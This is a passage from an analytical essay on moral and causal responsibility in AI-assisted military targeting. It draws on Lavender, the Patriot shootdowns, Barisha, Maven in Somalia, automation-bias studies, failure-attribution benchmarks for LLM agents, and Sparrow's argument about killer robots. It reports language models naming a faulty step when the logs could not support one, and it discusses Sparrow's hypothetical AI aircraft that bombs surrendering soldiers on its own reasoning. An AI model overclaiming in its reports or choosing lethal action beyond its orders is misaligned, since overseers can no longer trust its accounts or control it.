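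The scores depend on other modelling choices, however. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Her throw scores 1 if the model allows for Billy throwing and missing, and 1/2 if it rules that out because Billy never misses. The same question comes up about any safety check. Someone has to judge whether it is reasonable to imagine a legal adviser missing the tanker too, and the formula needs that judgement as an input. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition that takes into account what is normal, because ideas of normality affect what people call a cause.

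The effect of choosing what counts as normal is easiest to see when the harm is a rate. Suppose the specification allowed the recommendation module to pass 10% of false flags, and the officer's training standard was to reject 80% of wrong nominations. If both had met their standards, the officer would have approved about 4 civilian vehicles. The figure is 20 if only the module falls below standard, 16 if only the officer does, and 80 if both do, so the two failures together account for 76 extra vehicles. The module's failure adds 16 vehicles if it is counted first and 64 if it is counted after the officer's, for an average of 40. The same calculation for the officer gives 36. Most of the extra harm comes from the combination of failures, and Shapley's method splits that part evenly. Someone who thought an officer with ten seconds per nomination could fairly be expected to reject only 20%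 of wrong ones would use that as the officer's standard and assign all of the excess to the module.

Both measures apply to an event that has already happened. Douer and Meyer wanted a number that designers could use beforehand, and they criticise the 1/(k+1) approach because it deals with one known set of actions and leaves out chance. They measure how much a human adds to an aided decision, on average over many cases. Let Z be whether the system attacks a given object and Y be the software's classification of it. The human's share is H(Z|Y) / H(Z), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The denominator is the uncertainty about whether the system will attack, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the classification is known. The share is 0 if the human always follows the software, because the classification then fully predicts the attack, and 1 if the human ignores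 it, because the classification then doesn't help predict the attack.

Douer and Meyer calculated the human's share for a simplified weapon that classifies objects as targets or not and leaves the final decision to a human. One in five objects was a target. When the software was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, the human's share fell below 20%, and at more than three times it was close to 0. When the two were about equally good, the human's share was 40–60% if both were very good and 60–80% if both were poor. Disagreement about values could also raise the share. With software three times as good, a human who weighed the consequences of a mistake very differently from the designers had a share of 40–50%, compared with less than 10% for one who agreed with them. Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because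 the human may make the final decision and still have hardly any influence.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports later experiments in which the theoretical share predicted both how much people actually contributed and how responsible they felt. But a kill chain is more complicated than one person with one aid, and *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the same model, leaves more complex automation to future work. The weapon example also assumes that the human is perfectly rational and that the human and the software observe different, uncorrelated properties of the object. The second assumption fails when an officer looks at the same video as the detector.

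The result also depends heavily on which cases the average includes. In the 10,000-vehicle example with the blind spot, the officer's share is about 9%, because anyone who knows which vehicles the software nominated can predict almost every attack. But if one counts only the 142 or so nominated vehicles, the officer's share is 100%, because the software's output is the same for all of them and only the officer's choices determine which are attacked. The 9% describes the officer's influence on the traffic as a whole, but a relative of someone on the list would presumably care more about the 100%.

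### Why a causal share is not blame

The contractor's employee who assembled the training pictures for the tanker's detector did nothing wrong. But if better pictures would have prevented the family's death, she scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's scale, as high as the manager who cut the testing short. That score is correct because the scale measures only whether the outcome depended on what a person did.

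Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions. They observe that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether his act was morally wrong would also require considering what else he could have done. Their separate measure, the degree of blame, takes into account what a person knew. It is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations the person considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

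The officer's approval is decisive for every vehicle on the list, so the degree of blame for approving one without a check equals the probability, given what the officer knows, that the vehicle is civilian. That is 0.32 for an officer who knows only the module's test results and 0.70 for one who knows about the blind spot. Another officer might not have known about the blind spot but should have. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a patient dies from a drug because of high blood pressure that the doctor never measured. The doctor's degree of blame may be 0 based on what the doctor actually knew, but it is high based on what a careful doctor would have known. Chockler and Halpern leave the choice between the two to the court. For the officer, that choice depends on whether anyone had tested the modules together, whether the result reached the unit, and whether there was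 time to read it.

So the answer to the hardest moral question is one of the formula's inputs. A jury that divides fault into percentages likewise has to consider how people behaved as well as what they caused. The calculations can still correct a mistaken impression of the facts, such as the belief that the officer's review removed most of the errors, but they all depend on someone already knowing what each link did.

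### Can anyone find the faulty step?

Software engineers have a similar problem with teams of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that divide up a job, such as researching a question on the web, and pass messages to one another. When the final answer is wrong, someone has to find the step that caused the failure, a task engineers call failure attribution. Who&When, a test published in 2025, consists of 184 logs of failed runs. In each log, experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. The language model being tested reads a log and has to identify both.

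Early attempts to name the step where the error occurred were close to random guessing. Newer models do better but still miss it about half the time. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the same logs to recent models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 51% of the short logs, which average 9 steps, and 36% of the long ones, which average 29. It named the right agent in 67% of the short logs and 82% of the long ones. Naming the agent is easier partly because an agent may act many times in one log, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

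Some of the failure may lie in how the models answer, since their internal activations can contain information that doesn't reach the answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open models while the models processed the logs. For one model with seven billion parameters, the classifier picked the right step in 48% of the short logs, whereas the model's own answers were right in at most 14%.

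Many real failures leave much longer logs than these. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 natural failures, all reviewed by humans, with logs of about 156 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to the earliest step that led toward failure, and in 40 of them that step was a decision. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), researchers restarted software-writing agents from successive points in 47 failed runs to find when the agents could no longer succeed. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run. In seven of the runs, no explicit sign of failure appeared after the agent first edited the code.

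Human experts find the task hard too. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts each went through 289 logs and marked every step that contributed to the failure. They differed on the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. Often they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought they could start by writing code. The paper argues that many failures have no single faulty step and that earlier tests underrated the models by requiring one. Experts agreed somewhat more in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where first-round agreement was 0.72 on the faulty agent and 0.64 on the faulty step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

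The tests also follow different rules about whom to blame. According to *CoLFA* (2026), LongRCA Bench marks the earliest error that leads to the failure and is never corrected. When one agent instructs another, the fault lies with the instruction if it already contained the error, and with the recipient if the recipient departed from it. A step that only passes an error on is not the root cause. Chen and colleagues instead mark a later agent if it had the job of catching the error and missed it, since the system could still have recovered until then. For the tanker, the LongRCA rule points to the perception module's label, while Chen and colleagues' rule points to the officer, or to whichever check was supposed to catch a wrong label. Better models will not settle which rule is right, because the rules reflect different views of what a checker owes to the people upstream.

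One way to get an undisputed answer about where an error began is to introduce it deliberately. *Who&When Pro* replayed the start of successful runs exactly and then injected a mistake, which produced 12,326 failed runs with a known source of error. But an injected mistake can leave traces that a natural one doesn't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested a basic word-counting classifier that received one step at a time, so it could not compare a claim with earlier evidence. In runs from two agent systems, it picked the faulty step 95–100% of the time. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the injected error, so the last step with any reasoning was nearly always the faulty one. Models trained on these logs scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when plausible reasoning was added to the later steps.

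On another test that mixes injected and natural errors, a similar classifier tied with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at 50.3% each. The classifier found 66% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. If a company sold a tracing tool to an armed force based on its score on injected errors, that score would therefore be weak evidence that the tool could trace natural ones.

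All of this evidence comes from web research, coding and similar tasks. Errors in a kill chain might be easier to trace, because its modules have narrower jobs and numerical outputs, or harder, because the relevant steps can be years apart and belong to different agencies. Either way, it would be unwise to let a program name the culprit for a death based on these results, though it could suggest where human investigators should look first.

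### What the logs would have to contain

Investigators can trace an error only if the record contains it. Chen and colleagues compared complete logs with logs that left out each agent's inputs and the description of the system, such as the agents' settings and tools. Their main method identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30% with the complete logs, but only 54% and 17% with the partial ones. They also estimate that nobody could reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because those logs contain only what the agents produced, not what they received.

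Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, went further by removing one kind of information from the log at a time. Their faulty runs resemble an attack based on an old file. One component in an office workflow selects a valid reference that points to the wrong record, sometimes because the reference is out of date. The later components work correctly, and the system changes the wrong record. With the full log, five leading models found the faulty step in 34% to 97% of cases. The highest figures came from an artificial setting, however, and the same models found the faulty step in at most 24% of real failures from Chen and colleagues' collection.

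Zhu and Pu reduced the logs to what two common industry formats for recording software activity would keep. The models could still tell almost perfectly that something had gone wrong, but they found the faulty step at most 0.5% of the time. Nearly all their answers pointed to the moment when the damage became visible. In a kill chain that moment would be the strike or the approval, so relying on logs this sparse could shift blame towards the officer at the end.

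The most important thing to log was what the component selected in each decision. Without it, no model found any faulty step. The models also needed records of where each piece of information came from and which component acted. Records of what happened after the error could not replace any of this. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) makes a related criticism of logs that record only the messages between agents and lose the flow of information behind them. It proposes building a trace into the generated text so that investigators can recover who contributed what.

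For a targeting system, these results suggest a log with at least the following records.

| Error | Record needed to trace it |
|---|---|
| Dropped uncertainty | The score behind each label, and what the next module received |
| Threshold chosen upstream | The setting in force at the time, who chose it and when |
| Identity switch | Each match the tracker made between frames, and the alternatives it rejected |
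| One source counted twice | The original source and date of every item, kept through each summary and database entry |
| Shared blind spot | The version and training data of each module, and the results of testing them together |
| Approval without a check | What the officer's screen showed and for how long, including any warnings |

Even a detailed log can fit two explanations. Zhu and Pu built pairs of runs in which the error began in different places but the visible logs were identical, so the only correct answer was that the logs did not show where it began. They told the models that this answer was allowed. Claude Opus 5 still named a source in 12.5% of these cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max, in all of them. When Zhu and Pu instructed the models to rule out the alternatives first, the rate fell to 0% for Claude and 39% for GPT-5.5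 but stayed at 100% for the two Chinese models.

An investigator who has the system as well as its logs can change one input and run the chain again to see whether the truck still appears on the list. Chen and colleagues found that re-running failed tasks in this way raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30% to 33%, a small gain, but one based on an experiment. This test requires a copy of every module, setting and database entry as it was on the day. Armed forces update all of these during a war, and Palantir changed Maven after Minab, so unless someone preserved the February version, nobody can run the test on the system the planners used.

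## Does human approval put the responsibility on the approver?

Armed forces say that the person who approves a strike is responsible for it, even when software helped to prepare it. Admiral Cooper relied on this answer after Minab, when he said that humans would always make the final decision. An Israeli officer who ran a military data science centre, identified in the press only as Colonel Yoav, did the same in 2023 when he told a university audience that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions".

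The argument for holding the approver responsible is that the software cannot start an attack by itself and the approver is free to refuse, so the attack and any mistake in it are the approver's. Commanders have long relied on scouts, informants and maps that might be wrong, and they have remained responsible for their orders.

This argument assumes that the approver had enough time to examine the target, information that could reveal an error, the competence to recognise one, and real power to say no. The first three determine whether the approver could have foreseen the harm, and the fourth whether the approver could have acted otherwise. Porter and colleagues treat both as conditions for deserving blame. A signature on the approval form does not show whether these conditions were met.

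### Twenty seconds per target

The most detailed public account of approval under pressure comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who described a program called Lavender to the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. According to +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), the program learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. People above a threshold became potential targets. At its peak, early in the war that began in October 2023, the list held 37,000 names. One senior officer, B., said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought police officers and civil defence workers onto the list.

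About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. For junior militants, the sources said, the only remaining check was for an officer to confirm that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could not catch a male civilian listed by mistake, such as a man whose brother in Hamas had given him a phone.

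The 10% error rate probably understates the problem. Reviewers checked the sample for links to Hamas, a looser standard than being a fighter, and one source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants. Lowering the threshold would also have let in more errors than the sample showed.

The Israeli army rejects this account. In its statement to the Guardian, published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

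The two accounts are partly compatible, since the army was describing its directives and the officers were describing what they did. They conflict on whether the software predicts anything, and the army's denial that it does is weak. In his lecture, Colonel Yoav described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and ranks them. Staff then choose a threshold. The NZ Herald also describes Lavender as producing a percentage score for membership of a militant group. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on an international law blog, notes that the army does not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The 20-second figure comes only from the accounts of a few people. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the army gives them access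 to its systems.

If the officers described the practice accurately, one person spending 20 seconds on each name and working eight hours a day could have cleared all 37,000 in 26 days. Spending an hour on each would have taken a hundred analysts about six and a half weeks. A source who defended the practice said that in war there is no time to build a case against every target, and analysts were surely scarce. But the army could also have attacked fewer junior militants, whom another of the officers, C., called "unimportant people" not worth expensive bombs. The short review resulted from a decision about how many people to target.

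The most important decision was therefore to adopt the list as a whole. It resembles the decision people make in advance about which types of target an autonomous weapon may attack. The commanders who adopted the list had a sample, a staff and the power to refuse, and they accepted a known rate of error. According to two of the sources, the army also permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, so these strikes would have been expected to kill many civilians even if every name had been right.

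The officers who had 20 seconds to check each name could not tell which names were wrong, but they knew some were. If one in ten was wrong and the errors were independent, an officer who approved 50 names in a day had a 99.5% chance of approving at least one wrong name. That knowledge makes it hard to excuse the officers completely, though they had far less control than the people who designed the procedure.

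### The Patriot crews of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft. On 23 March a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

A British board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted the criteria for one. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had less information about what was in the sky than other units did. They had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly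 and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

The crew could refuse to fire, and they were formally the safeguard against this mistake. But their only evidence was the classification they needed to check, and if it was right, waiting might have got them killed. Most of what they lacked was controlled by other people, such as the engineers who set the classification criteria and the officers who deployed the battery without its radios.

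The second case shows that even the act of approval can be unclear. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes it in his 2018 book *Army of None*. A false track of an incoming ballistic missile appeared, and a commander ordered the Patriot battery's launchers brought to readiness. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The commander's order led to the launch, but it was only an order to prepare. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

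Human judgement can also fail. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. Because the correct information was available on the ship, the case for blaming the people involved in the decision is much stronger than it is for the Patriot crews, although the Vincennes crew also had only minutes to act and was under threat.

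### Barisha

A correct detection can also end in a wrongful death. On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, that the software detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and maimed their passenger, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

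The Pentagon maintained that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) examined a redacted copy of the military's assessment, which NPR obtained by suing. An aircraft had fired the warning shots across the road 15 to 20 metres ahead of the van, which at 15 miles per hour gave the driver two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The men had driven 165 metres along the road before the warning, which takes about 25 seconds at that speed. A pilot thought explosions after the first hit meant the van carried weapons, but the assessment could not establish what had exploded. Central Command later found no record of the intelligence file on the men that its analyst had recommended. After NPR's investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

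If Manson's account is right, the perception module correctly detected a vehicle on the road. Whether the people in it were hostile was a human judgement, so the approver bears much of the responsibility in this case. The commander had some excuse, because it was night, troops were on the ground a few hundred metres ahead of the van, and American forces had fought combatants at the nearby intersection moments earlier. But the detection also created a decision that would not otherwise have arisen at that moment, and it provided no information about who was in the van. Anyone who adds a detector to an operation like this needs to plan for the minute after a detection, for example by keeping a second camera free to follow the vehicle.

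### Somalia before and after Maven

One raid cannot show whether human approval generally filters out the errors of such software. There is a larger record for Somalia, where the monitoring group Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes since 2007. Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the Airwars figures that Shabibi's investigation used for the two years on either side of that date.

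| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The other 19 deaths occurred because the average strike killed more civilians.

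Neither part can be attributed to Maven alone. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted a rule requiring near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Donald Bolduc, the general who then led American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". Officers lower in the chain of command also gained the authority to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The rule changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" column includes some strikes made under the looser standard.

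Strike numbers in Somalia have continued to follow the president's policy. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 48 strikes under President Biden and at least 207 so far in Trump's second term, although Maven had reached the country before either period began. The early software may not have contributed much anyway. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it. Even after they found some use for it, more than half of its detections were wrong.

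Shabibi found no evidence in Somalia that adding AI to a chain with a human at the end makes strikes more careful, which counts against the claim that it does. The figures do not show that Maven killed more civilians, because the rules on who could approve a strike, and on what standard of proof, changed at almost the same time as the software, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

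### What experiments show about approvers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Participants' reliance on an aid also depended on how competent the researchers said it was and how hard the task was.

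The participants were members of the public and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the result does not transfer directly to a targeting cell. But if the same curve applies there, a short course, such as the eight-hour one the Army planned for Maven, could leave officers in the most dangerous part of the curve, where they know enough to trust a system but not enough to doubt it.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues made the stakes more vivid in experiments also published in 2024. More than 500 people played drone operators who decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian from images they had seen briefly. Beforehand, the researchers showed them pictures of civilian victims and told them that the robot advising them could be wrong. The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision in roughly 58% of cases in one experiment and 67%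 in the other. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final ones about 50%, so following the bad advice made them less accurate than they were alone.

In a 2025 study by Alexander Salatino and colleagues, military cadets played drone operators, first without help and then with advice from an AI that leaned either towards attacking or towards holding back. In the morally difficult cases, where an attack risked killing civilians, the cadets' choices shifted with the advice. They also reported feeling less responsible when either version advised them. Under the official answer, the approver is fully responsible, but AI advice appears to weaken the approver's own sense of responsibility.

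Training in AI does not fully protect people from bad advice either, at least in medicine. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through a set of cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, some of the advice contained deliberate errors. Those doctors were about 73% accurate, against 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound. The sample is small, but the doctors had more training than most users of a targeting system are likely to get.

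None of these studies observed officers in a real targeting cell, where a wrong approval can end a career and a missed target can get people on the officer's own side killed. Those pressures could make officers more careful or more compliant. Testimony from real cells is mostly anecdotal, but it is consistent with the experiments. One officer told Manson he agreed with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

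### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, such a person may become what Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system he or she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the system and the institutions behind it. Elish developed the idea in a 2019 article from civil cases, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. She argues that people misplace blame by treating the last person to touch the controls as the one who was in control.

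The military cases only partly fit Elish's idea. The British board traced the Tornado's loss to equipment, rules and training rather than singling out the Patriot crew, which shows that a competent inquiry can look beyond the person closest to the event. At Barisha, the official account blamed the men in the van. At Minab, anonymous officials first blamed human analysts and later, in part, reliance on AI, while the officer who approved the target remained unnamed. The idea works better as a warning about where blame tends to go when nobody investigates than as a prediction for every case.

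One reply is that officers differ from an unlucky operator because they choose a profession in which they answer for things they cannot personally check. They also know that the software can fail, and they can demand better tools or refuse to use bad ones, as the special operators who disconnected Maven in Somalia did. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens went further in a 2015 paper on automated warfare, proposing that a person of sufficiently high rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous system does. They argued that the prestige of the post would fairly compensate for the risk, and that victims would know whom to hold responsible.

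This reply is convincing for senior commanders, who can delay a system's introduction, order joint tests of its modules or cut the number of targets. It is much weaker for a junior officer using a system like Lavender. B. said that superiors "really shouted at us" for more targets, and an officer ordered to produce targets faster has little room to demand a better tool. Volunteering to take responsibility also solves less of the problem than Champagne and Tonkens hope. A commander who accepts responsibility beforehand can be made to resign or pay, but agreeing to take the blame does not put the commander at fault or clear a manager who skipped a test. If it did, a company could escape responsibility by finding a general willing to accept it.

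### When approval moves responsibility

Approval usually adds a responsible person to the chain without removing anyone, because one person can gain responsibility without another losing it. The manager who refused the tester two more weeks is equally at fault whether the officer who later approved the strike on the tanker was careless or careful.

Human approval can shift responsibility away from the people upstream if they have told the approver what could go wrong. Suppose the integrator warned the unit that nobody had tested the module on water tankers and passed on the score of 0.55, and a second drone was free to look. An officer who approved the strike without using the drone would bear most of the blame for the family's death, and the integrator little or none. The warning has to reach the approver in time and in terms that he or she can act on, so a line in a manual that the unit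 never received would not be enough.

When the approver had no way to find the error, approval only appears to move responsibility to them. If the tracker had swapped the two trucks under the bridge, even a careful officer would have approved the strike on the tanker. Responsibility for the error then stays with the people who built, tested and accepted the tracker, and with the commander who assigned an officer to approve strikes and called that a safeguard.

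An approver who knows that a real check is impossible and signs anyway falls between these. That person is responsible for choosing to sign, though less so the harder it was to refuse. Those who took away the time or information needed for a real check are responsible for making it impossible.

| Case | What the approver lacked | Who could have supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender, on the sources' account | Time, and the intelligence behind each name | The commanders who authorised the lists and wanted more targets |
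| Patriot and the Tornado | A second source on the aircraft, and training on false alarms | The Army, and the engineers who set the classification criteria |
| Barisha | Time, and any knowledge of who was in the van | The planners of the raid; the commander, if the attack could have waited |

In July 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would turn one of these conditions into law. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would require human oversight or approval of lethal force. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. The second requirement is more useful because it gives the approver something to check the AI's target against. But a bad source could satisfy it. The entry for the Minab school was in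 a database that staff updated by hand, so it might well have counted as confirmation from outside the AI. A rule requiring a recent and independent source would come closer to what an approver needs.

Commanders can also test whether approval is working by counting refusals. If about one name in ten is wrong, officers who can recognise errors should refuse about one in ten. If a unit refuses almost nothing, either its list is far better than its own sample indicated or its approvers are not filtering it, and checking a second sample, taken from the approved names, would show which. The test requires no knowledge of any particular strike, and it gives the commander notice. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) warn in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that insisting on human oversight where it is ineffective can divert attention from other safeguards. A commander who has seen that almost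 nothing is refused and keeps relying on the approvals can no longer plausibly say that the officers were the safeguard.

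## Who is morally to blame when many people each did a part?

Commanders who keep relying on a check they know is meaningless deserve blame, but a wrongful death can also result from a chain in which nobody did anything so bad. Just war theory, the branch of philosophy about when and how it is right to fight, treats this as a serious problem. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), its best-known modern book, Michael Walzer wrote that there can be no justice in war without "responsible men and women". If he is right, there is something wrong with a way of killing that regularly leaves nobody responsible for the deaths, even if it kills fewer people than the alternatives.

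### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow turned this demand into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. The AI understands the situation and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes trial, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is an AI.

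Sparrow starts from the premise that someone must be morally responsible for each death in war, and not merely a cause of it. He thinks we owe this even to enemy soldiers, because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. He also argues that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why, and that wars would become crueller if there were nobody to prosecute. He accepts that accidents happen in which nobody is at fault, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, and he considers this part of what is wrong with landmines.

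He then rules out the candidates one at a time. The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent, but if they were careful, they have two defences. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

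A commander who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow thinks commanders were responsible in the same way for the weapons that existed in 2007. But if a weapon really chose its own targets, the commander's order would influence its actions without determining them. The more autonomous the weapon, the less fair it would be to hold the commander responsible for what it did.

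The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow argues that only a being we could punish or reward can be responsible, and that punishment must cause suffering that could move us to sympathy. Destroying a robot would not be punishment unless the robot suffered. If it did, it would be a moral person, and sending it to die in a soldier's place would bring no moral gain.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons most closely to child soldiers. Children are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but they understand too little to be responsible for what they do. He expects the same to be true of autonomous weapons for the foreseeable future. An army could declare the commanding officer responsible, but that would be unfair to the officer, and declaring nobody responsible would be unfair to the dead. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

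### Where critics disagree

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) rejects Sparrow's claim about the commander. He accepts that people are responsible only for what they control, but argues that the commander controls more than Sparrow thinks. The commander controls an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations where the commander gives the order, and in none where the commander doesn't. A commander who sends an autonomous aircraft to patrol a region therefore controls whether anyone there faces the risk of a bombing, but not whether the aircraft bombs one particular column, since in a similar situation it might have bombed another column or none. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer is clearly not innocent, even though he does not control which captive dies.

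A person can be responsible for a risk without deserving blame for it. Himmelreich gives the example of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and one ranger die. The leader has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, but deserves blame only if it was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich thinks commanders will usually know enough to be responsible, because armed forces test their weapons and tell commanders how often the weapons fail. This assumption is less secure for kill chains. An officer may have an accurate test certificate for each module but not know of a blind spot the modules share. That officer controls whether to take a risk without knowing how large it is.

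Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think Sparrow is wrong even about child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and sent them out to kill. Kony and his lieutenants are plainly responsible for those killings, even though the children had some independence. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is almost competent to do it is negligent, like handing a learner the car keys and staying at home. The same applies to commanders who deploy nearly autonomous weapons.

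Simpson and Müller also reject Sparrow's first premise, that someone must answer for each killing. Their example is a bridge designed to carry a certain load and survive certain weather. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck despite a posted five-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. They call the required degree of reliability the *tolerance level*, and they argue that a weapon can have one as well. Some of its killings of civilians would then be tragic and would wrong the victims, but nobody would be to blame.

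Simpson and Müller set two conditions for using an autonomous weapon. It must expose the enemy's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. One objection is that the weapon moves danger from soldiers to civilians who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller reply by comparing these civilians to villagers in a valley that floods. A dam built upstream might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers have no complaint if their overall risk of drowning falls.

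In the earlier example with 10,000 vehicles, the officer approved 80 civilian vehicles, but would have approved about 4 even if both the officer and the recommendation module had met their standards. On Simpson and Müller's view, nobody is to blame for those 4 if the standards were strict enough, but somebody is to blame for the other 76. We cannot tell from a single death which group it belongs to. Simpson and Müller make the same point about an anti-malarial drug. One patient's hallucinations do not prove that the drug is defective, and only the rate among many patients can. They add that the drug's maker may owe compensation even when it is blameless.

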